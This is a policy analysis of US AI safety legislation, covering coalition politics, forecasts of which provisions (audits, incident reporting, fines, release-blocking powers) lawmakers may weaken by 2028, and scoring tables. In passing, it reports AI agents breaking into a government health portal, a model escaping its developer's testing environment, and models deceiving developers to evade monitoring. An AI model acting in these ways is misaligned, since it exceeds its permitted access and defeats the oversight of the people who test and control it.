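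The November elections suggest that views on AI are not yet strongly held. Hashim judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates in both parties campaigned on it, according to WilmerHale, but they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters who are angry about issues such as data centres may not care about safety rules such as audits of safety plans.

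AI only partly meets the condition of visible harm. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach with minor effects is a much weaker argument for new duties than 49,000 deaths. The three-month silence may be more useful to campaigners, because General Motors also damaged itself more by its treatment of a critic than by the design of any one car.

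The AI safety movement is more durable than it was a few years ago. Several advocacy groups work full time on AI safety bills, and labour organisations backed California's SB 53. Child-safety groups have members in every state and, unlike groups concerned with future catastrophes, can point to particular children who came to harm. But unions usually take positions that protect their members' jobs. In 2011 the Screen Actors Guild and other entertainment unions supported SOPA because they thought piracy threatened their members' work.

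AI companies' own staff are a new source of support. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the 87 internet engineers in 2010, they can contradict an industry's technical claims with some authority. Many signed even though a slowdown might make their shares less valuable. But the letter asks for tools and international cooperation, so a legislator could agree with it without voting for an audit or a fine.

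Anthropic and some of its rivals have called for federal rules, but those rules would also cover them. No allied company is in the position Cipla was in, making money whenever the campaign won. Auditing firms might eventually fill that role, but few exist yet.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a recorded vote. They will choose committee chairs, call witnesses and decide which bills reach the floor. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Ribicoff's hearings suggest that new hearings could matter more than any poll, because his produced a detailed proposal and were already under way when the scandal broke. Any bill could still be vetoed and, in most cases, would need 60 votes in the Senate. These were not obstacles for the car safety law, which nobody in either chamber voted against.

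The condition most clearly missing is a simple demand. There are several competing proposals, and few voters could say which they support. The employees want tools for slowing development. The SAFE AI Act outline combines several duties with an emergency power to stop models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress.

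Defending state laws is much easier. The demand is still simple, state officials still have a direct stake, and the coalition only needs to stop a bill. The public is therefore better placed to keep the duties that California, New York and Illinois have imposed than to win new ones from Congress.

### How the coalition could split

A bill that combines new federal duties with an override of state laws would divide the 2025 coalition. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on developing AI models but not on using them. Child-safety groups would keep most of the laws they care about, and many governors and attorneys general would keep most of their consumer protection powers, but groups worried about catastrophic accidents would lose the three state laws written to address them. In effect, the draft makes Blackburn's exemption much wider. Still, 203 state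 legislators objected to the draft.

Unions might settle for limits on replacing workers with AI, and residents near data centres might settle for lower electricity bills. These are reasonable goals, but neither would make a dangerous model safer. Developers that support regulation could also leave the coalition once they had a national standard they liked. People who want to ban superintelligent AI may reject an audit law because they see it as approving what they want to stop, and their demands may frighten off Republicans who would have voted for audits.

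The developing countries at Doha received a similar offer. A declaration limited to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria would have covered the most sympathetic patients, and countries mainly concerned with HIV could have accepted it. Instead, the developing countries held out for wording that covered public health in general. Six years later, Thailand began issuing compulsory licences for heart and cancer drugs, which would have been much harder to defend if the declaration had listed only three diseases. Child-safety groups could likewise refuse any override that spares only the laws they need. They would be risking a fairly certain gain for someone else's cause, and AI safety groups have not yet offered them much in return.

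## Which AI safety provisions are most likely to be weakened

If Congress writes a bill that splits this coalition, some safety duties will be weakened sooner than others, and copyright and patent history suggests they will be the ones few voters follow. Lawmakers and officials repeatedly changed terms that drew little public attention, such as whether damages counted each copied work separately or when the Patent Office could refuse a petition. This pattern should carry over to AI because it depended on who was paying attention.

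### Limits of the comparison with intellectual property

Copyright law gave companies rights, whereas safety law gives them duties, which they can oppose by blocking bills. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so proposed duties should do worse than the copyright record suggests. Duties already in force should be safer, because developers would need a new law to remove them. But these duties are easier to weaken through neglect than copyrights are. A copyright owner will sue when somebody ignores the copyright, while nobody immediately loses money if a state stops enforcing a reporting deadline.

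Some AI companies want safety duties. Anthropic backed SB 53 and several of its rivals have called for federal rules, whereas no studio lobbied for a shorter copyright term. This support should lower the estimated risk of weakening for duties that leading developers already meet, such as publishing a safety plan, but it matters much less for duties they have so far avoided.

AI law also changes faster. Congress took 15 years to pass a statute after the Copyright Office made its 1961 proposals. Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety parts of their June 2026 draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, after seven weeks of consultation, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. California added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it by September. Legislators can repair a bad exemption as quickly as they grant one, so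 this speed should widen the range of each estimate without raising or lowering the estimate itself. It also makes forecasts beyond 2028 little better than guesses.

Finally, AI differs from copyright because an accident could kill people. Public anger could then strengthen a bill within weeks, as it did with car safety in 1966. Smaller incidents already come up in the debate. In a statement released with the FRONTIER Act, Lori Trahan's office cited an advanced model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The main estimates assume no serious accident before the end of 2028.

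### Five questions for each provision

A simple way to compare provisions is to ask five questions about each and score every answer from 0 to 2. A higher total means weakening is more likely.

- How much does it cost each firm? 0 for little more than staff time, 1 if it could expose secrets or give evidence to people suing the company, 2 if it could delay a release or cost more than 1 percent of annual revenue.
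- Would voters notice a change? 0 if it would make the news, 1 if mainly organised groups would notice, 2 if hardly anyone would.
- Is the industry united? 0 if leading developers mostly accept the duty, 1 if they disagree, 2 if nearly all would prefer it weaker.
- Can outsiders check compliance? 0 if the public can, 1 if only an official or auditor can check properly, 2 if usually only the company knows.
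- Can it change without a public vote? 0 if only a legislature can change it, 1 if somebody else can settle part of what it requires, 2 if officials can decline to use it case by case.

Adding the scores gives the five questions equal weight, but only for convenience. A duty is scored as more likely to be weakened if nobody can check whether companies obey it, because such a duty is hard to defend. The effect could also run the other way, since a company can quietly ignore a duty that nobody can check and so may not bother to lobby against it. The scores are based on the assumption that this second effect matters less.

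Illinois's yearly outside audit shows how the method works.

- Cost: 1. The fee is tiny beside a large developer's revenue, but auditors may see unreleased models.
- Voters: 2. Few people could say what an audit of a safety plan covers, let alone notice a change to it.
- Industry: 1. Developers that already pay for audits gain if their rivals must pay too, while business groups have opposed audit duties.
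- Checking: 1. An auditor can see whether the company cooperated, but the public mostly cannot.
- Public vote: 1. Bullock points out that the law relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", so whoever writes those standards will decide how demanding an audit is.

The total is 6 out of 10. No formula turns that score into a probability, so the estimate is based on two ways the duty could be weakened or removed by the end of 2028. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Illinois postpones, narrows or repeals it, and a 30 percent chance that Congress overrides the state laws on frontier models. If Congress does, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the federal audit duty is weaker or missing. The chance of weakening through Congress is then 12 percent (0.30 × 0.40). The chance that neither happens is about 70 percent (0.80 × 0.88), which leaves a 30 percent chance that the duty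 is weakened or removed. Since all three inputs are guesses, a range of 20 to 40 percent is more realistic.

The figure is only 40 percent because a federal audit could be stricter than the one it replaced. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft called for an audit every six months, gave auditors access to unredacted material and let a federal official order extra audits after an incident.

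An audit duty in a new bill is more likely to be weakened. California and New York removed theirs before their bills became law, and only Illinois kept one. *How commercial stakes in AI may shape future safety law* estimates a 45 to 65 percent chance that a new audit duty will be weakened, if the bill passes.

The same questions give these scores for the other provisions.

| Provision | Cost | Voters | Industry | Checking | Public vote | Total |
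|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting after harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Published safety plans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Stronger state laws | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Liability | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Independent audits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Coverage thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reporting before harm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
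| Power to block or correct a release | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Fines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Amodei has proposed a government power to block risky training, which might justify a 1 for industry unity on that provision. The score is 2 because Anthropic's own October draft made such a power hard to use.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

All the percentages here are the author's estimates, based on both the scores and whether a provision is already law. The first table covers provisions that at least one state has enacted. In that table, replacing a state duty with an equally strong federal one does not count as weakening.

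| Provision already in force or enacted | Author's estimate | Likely form of weakening | Outcome to check by 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | 5–15% | Fewer required details | No law makes large developers in California publish a plan, follow it and review it yearly |
| Reporting after harm | 10–20% | A longer federal deadline | Developers in New York have more than 72 hours to report an incident that caused death or injury |
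| Whistleblower protection | 10–25% | A federal rule that covers only breaches of law | Safety staff in California lose protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous activity |
| Independent audits | 20–40% | Postponement, or a looser federal audit | Large developers in Illinois face a later, narrower or less frequent audit than the state's law now requires |
| Coverage thresholds | 20–40% | A revenue test for every duty | A state or federal law raises or adds a size threshold, so that a duty in one of the three state laws covers fewer developers |
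| Stronger state laws | 20–40% | An override limited to catastrophic risks, perhaps for a few years | A federal statute in force forbids states to go beyond it on frontier safety |

A federal override would affect most of these rows at once, so their outcomes are not independent. Without an override, the three state laws will probably stay much as they are.

The second table covers provisions that American lawmakers have proposed but mostly not enacted, including fines much larger than today's. Each estimate assumes that a bill containing the provision when introduced becomes law by the end of 2028, because we can learn little from a failed bill about which of its parts were weakest.

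| Provision in a new federal law | Author's estimate | Likely form of weakening | Outcome to check by 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting before harm | 45–65% | A requirement to show injury or greater risk first | Developers can keep quiet about stolen model weights in cases where the first text required a report |
| Power to block or correct a release | 65–85% | A court order or proof of imminent danger | The government must meet a condition that the first text did not contain |
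| Liability | 60–80% | Protection for companies that pass an audit or follow their plan | The law drops the duty of care or adds a defence missing from the first text |
| Fines | 55–75% | A cap on related violations | The maximum fine for a breach lasting 90 days is lower than in the first text |

Safety plans have the lowest estimate because companies already write them and can make them vaguer without a change in the law. The table does not count cases where a company promises less in its plan. A federal agency could address vague plans if it had the rule-making power in the June draft, which included setting a minimum quality for them.

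The chance that reporting before harm is weakened would be nearer 80 percent if the states were the only guide, since California and New York no longer require a theft to be reported unless someone is hurt. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. Congress could therefore restore early reporting of thefts while dropping reports of this kind of deception.

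A federal law that looks equivalent to California's could weaken whistleblower protections. The June draft covered only breaches of federal law, and it left out California's requirements to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the gap is easy to fix. Bullock points to a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law.

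Thresholds can let developers escape safety duties in two ways. First, a revenue threshold can exempt a well-funded laboratory that has almost no sales. The June draft would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from all of the frontier duties, whereas the state laws impose some duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever their revenue. Second, a computing threshold can miss companies because developers seldom publish how much computing they used. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, but the list is probably incomplete.

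The Senate's September draft contained both provisions with the highest estimates. Stan reports that companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that they could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. The word "goal" would let a company argue that it tried. The right to go to court is a reasonable protection against an official who blocks a model by mistake, but it becomes a serious weakness if the model stays on sale while the case continues. The senators negotiating the bill, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

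Fines could fall even if the stated penalty stays at $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft might have capped a continuing violation at that amount for each day, while the state laws have no clear daily cap. A company that broke several rules on the same day might then owe less under federal law. However, state attorneys general would have shared the power to enforce the federal rules. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) argues in an FAQ that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If one official declined to enforce a duty, others still could.

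State laws may also be weakened without a vote in Congress. The December 2025 executive order provides for lawsuits and threatens funding, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a plan for two federal commissions to write rules meant to supersede state ones. None of this would count as an override in the table, which includes only overrides by statute, but a state that fears losing a grant might cut back its own law.

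### Testing the scores on past bills

The method should at least fit past events, so the table shows how often lawmakers weakened each provision in four cases: SB 53 between July 2025 and its signing, New York's RAISE Act from introduction to final text, the audit duty in Illinois, and Congress's attempt to suspend state laws in 2025.

| Provision | Score | Times weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting after harm | 2 | 0 of 2 |
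| Published safety plans | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Whistleblower protection | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Stronger state laws | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Liability | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Independent audits | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Coverage thresholds | 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Reporting before harm | 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Power to block or correct a release | 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Fines | 7 | 2 of 2 |

Lawmakers weakened provisions scoring 6 or more in 9 of 10 instances, and those scoring 5 or less in 3 of 8. A rule that predicts weakening only at scores of 6 or more would have been right in 14 of the 18 instances.

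The method's 14 correct predictions are weak evidence that it works. Predicting that lawmakers would weaken everything would have been right 12 times, and a rule based on cost alone, which predicts weakening for everything except safety plans, would also have been right 14 times. The other four questions therefore add nothing to accuracy in this test, though they may help predict what form a change will take. The author also knew the results when choosing the questions and assigning the scores, which gave the method an unfair advantage, and it still did no better than the simpler rule.

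The method's clearest failure is on whistleblower protections, which both states cut even though a score of 4 suggested little risk of that. CSIS describes such protections as highly effective and inexpensive, and calls their removal from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity. New York may have cut some of them because they overlapped with labour law. Raising the score now would make it fit these outcomes but would not make the method better at predicting others.

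The scoring would also have been wrong about two EU provisions. The EU's power to have a model withdrawn and its fines of up to 3 percent of turnover for developers of general-purpose models would both score 7, yet the 2026 amendments left both unchanged. Both were already law by then, which is one reason to estimate a lower chance of weakening for enacted provisions than their scores alone would suggest.

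Bills that legislators have not yet decided offer a fairer test. The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). So far, the bill has changed in ways that contradict the method's predictions. Between June and July, the sponsors limited the override of state laws to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and tightened the audit and reporting duties. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, quoted by the Office of Lori Trahan, saw "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, now supports the bill.

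These accounts come from the sponsors' side, but a narrower override is a real concession to the states. That concession does not yet prove the method wrong, because SB 53 also grew stronger in July 2025 but had lost its audits by September. The FRONTIER Act has not yet gone through the stage at which California made its cuts to SB 53.

Three state bills could also provide tests:

- Michigan's H.B. 4668 requires audits and covers some models that cost only $5 million to train, if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year. The method predicts that legislators will cut both before the bill passes. CSIS also thinks the audits may go.
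- New York's A. 11636 would add audits to the RAISE Act. The method predicts a later start or a narrower audit.
- Massachusetts's S. 2630 relies on published plans and incident reports, and only asks developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. The method predicts few changes to the plans, so heavy cuts there would count against it.

Any of these bills that has not passed when its two-year session ends must be reintroduced in 2027. The text introduced then would become the new baseline, but comparing it with the old text would also be useful because a sponsor may drop a duty before anyone has to vote on it.

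### Prediction markets and expert forecasts

No published forecast covers which safety provisions lawmakers will weaken. Several cover whether Congress will override state laws, the most important assumption behind the first table of estimates. In March 2026, Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent, with only 13 traders. If the monthly chance stayed the same, the probability for the 25 months to the end of 2028 would be about 50 percent (1 − 0.76^2.5).

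The author's central estimate is 30 percent, for two reasons. Congress passed no override between March and early December, which suggests that the monthly chance was lower than traders thought. Manifold's question also counts a law that merely penalises states for regulating AI, or that overrides some other kind of AI rule. A closer match, Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, stood at 50 percent in April, but it had only one trader, so it reflects one person's opinion. Before the midterms, LawAI judged that the push for a federal deal would most likely produce no deal.

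Markets on new federal duties gave similar odds. In May, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 27 percent and Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* at 26 percent, even though an executive order would also have counted for the latter. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) records a 35 percent forecast that the federal government would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. That figure dates from before the Mythos model changed the debate in Washington, so it may be too low. If it is even roughly right, there is a good chance that the estimates for new federal provisions will never be tested, because there may be no law to compare with its first draft.

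Crowd forecasts of AI regulation have a mixed record. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasters ended at a 1 percent chance of substantive federal AI regulation before 2026, and none passed. As of February 2026, Good Judgment Open's forecasters gave a 72 percent chance that a court would stop California from enforcing part of SB 53 by 10 October 2026 (*Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court*, 2025). That was probably too high, since in July State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, was still waiting to see whether California's law would be among the Justice Department's first targets.

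### How four events would change the estimates

The table gives the author's central estimate for six provisions under each scenario. The first three rows concern a new federal law, and the rest concern the state laws already passed.

| Provision | No major change | Serious accident | Leading companies split | National minimum only | Economic downturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting before harm | 55% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
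| Power to block or correct a release | 75% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Fines | 65% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Independent audits in Illinois | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Coverage thresholds | 30% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Federal override of stronger state laws | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

A serious accident here means one that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, roughly the threshold for a catastrophe in the newer state laws. Such an accident would most help provisions that require reporting before harm occurs and those that grant the power to block a release. The case for early reporting would be especially strong if the developer had known of a warning sign and kept quiet. An accident would help fines less, because even in 1966, when voters were angry at General Motors, a Senate committee capped the penalties. A federal override of state laws would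 also become more likely, because Congress would be more likely to pass some federal law and the companies would still ask for a single standard in return.

The effect would also depend on the kind of accident. If criminals used a stolen model, legislators might concentrate on security and leave audit rules unchanged. If a small developer caused the accident, critics would challenge the thresholds. The government might also rely on laws written for other purposes instead of passing new ones, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

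If leading companies split, at least one would campaign for specific provisions in a bill while another campaigned against them. The database bills suggest that this could end in stalemate, with no new federal law and the state laws still in place, so the override estimate falls to 20 percent. Legislators might also learn enough from the rivals' arguments, as Callander hopes, to write a clearer reporting duty. A split would do little to improve the prospects of the power to block a release, since even companies that disagree about audits would prefer to keep control of their own releases.

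If a national law set only a minimum, it could not override stricter state laws, so the estimated chance of an override falls to zero. The estimate for Illinois's audits falls from 30 to 20 percent because only the state could weaken them. But the new federal duties would probably be weaker, because companies would not get uniform rules in return for accepting them. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act outline, which would set only a minimum, may therefore have to accept a lower federal standard to keep the states free to exceed it.

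An economic downturn would make it easier to argue that safety rules lead to job losses. The European Commission used a similar argument about competitiveness to justify its 2026 amendments, even without a recession. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. But Anthropic completed its record share sale later that month, so a market fall alone is a poor sign of a downturn. A better sign would be two or three quarters of falling revenue at the leading developers, followed by requests to postpone audits.

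A downturn could lead to stricter rules instead of relief, depending on its cause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crisis because voters blamed the banks. If data centre builders defaulted on their debts and caused lenders to fail, voters might blame AI companies in the same way. Legislators would then have less reason to grant relief, though they would probably write new rules on debt well before any on model safety.
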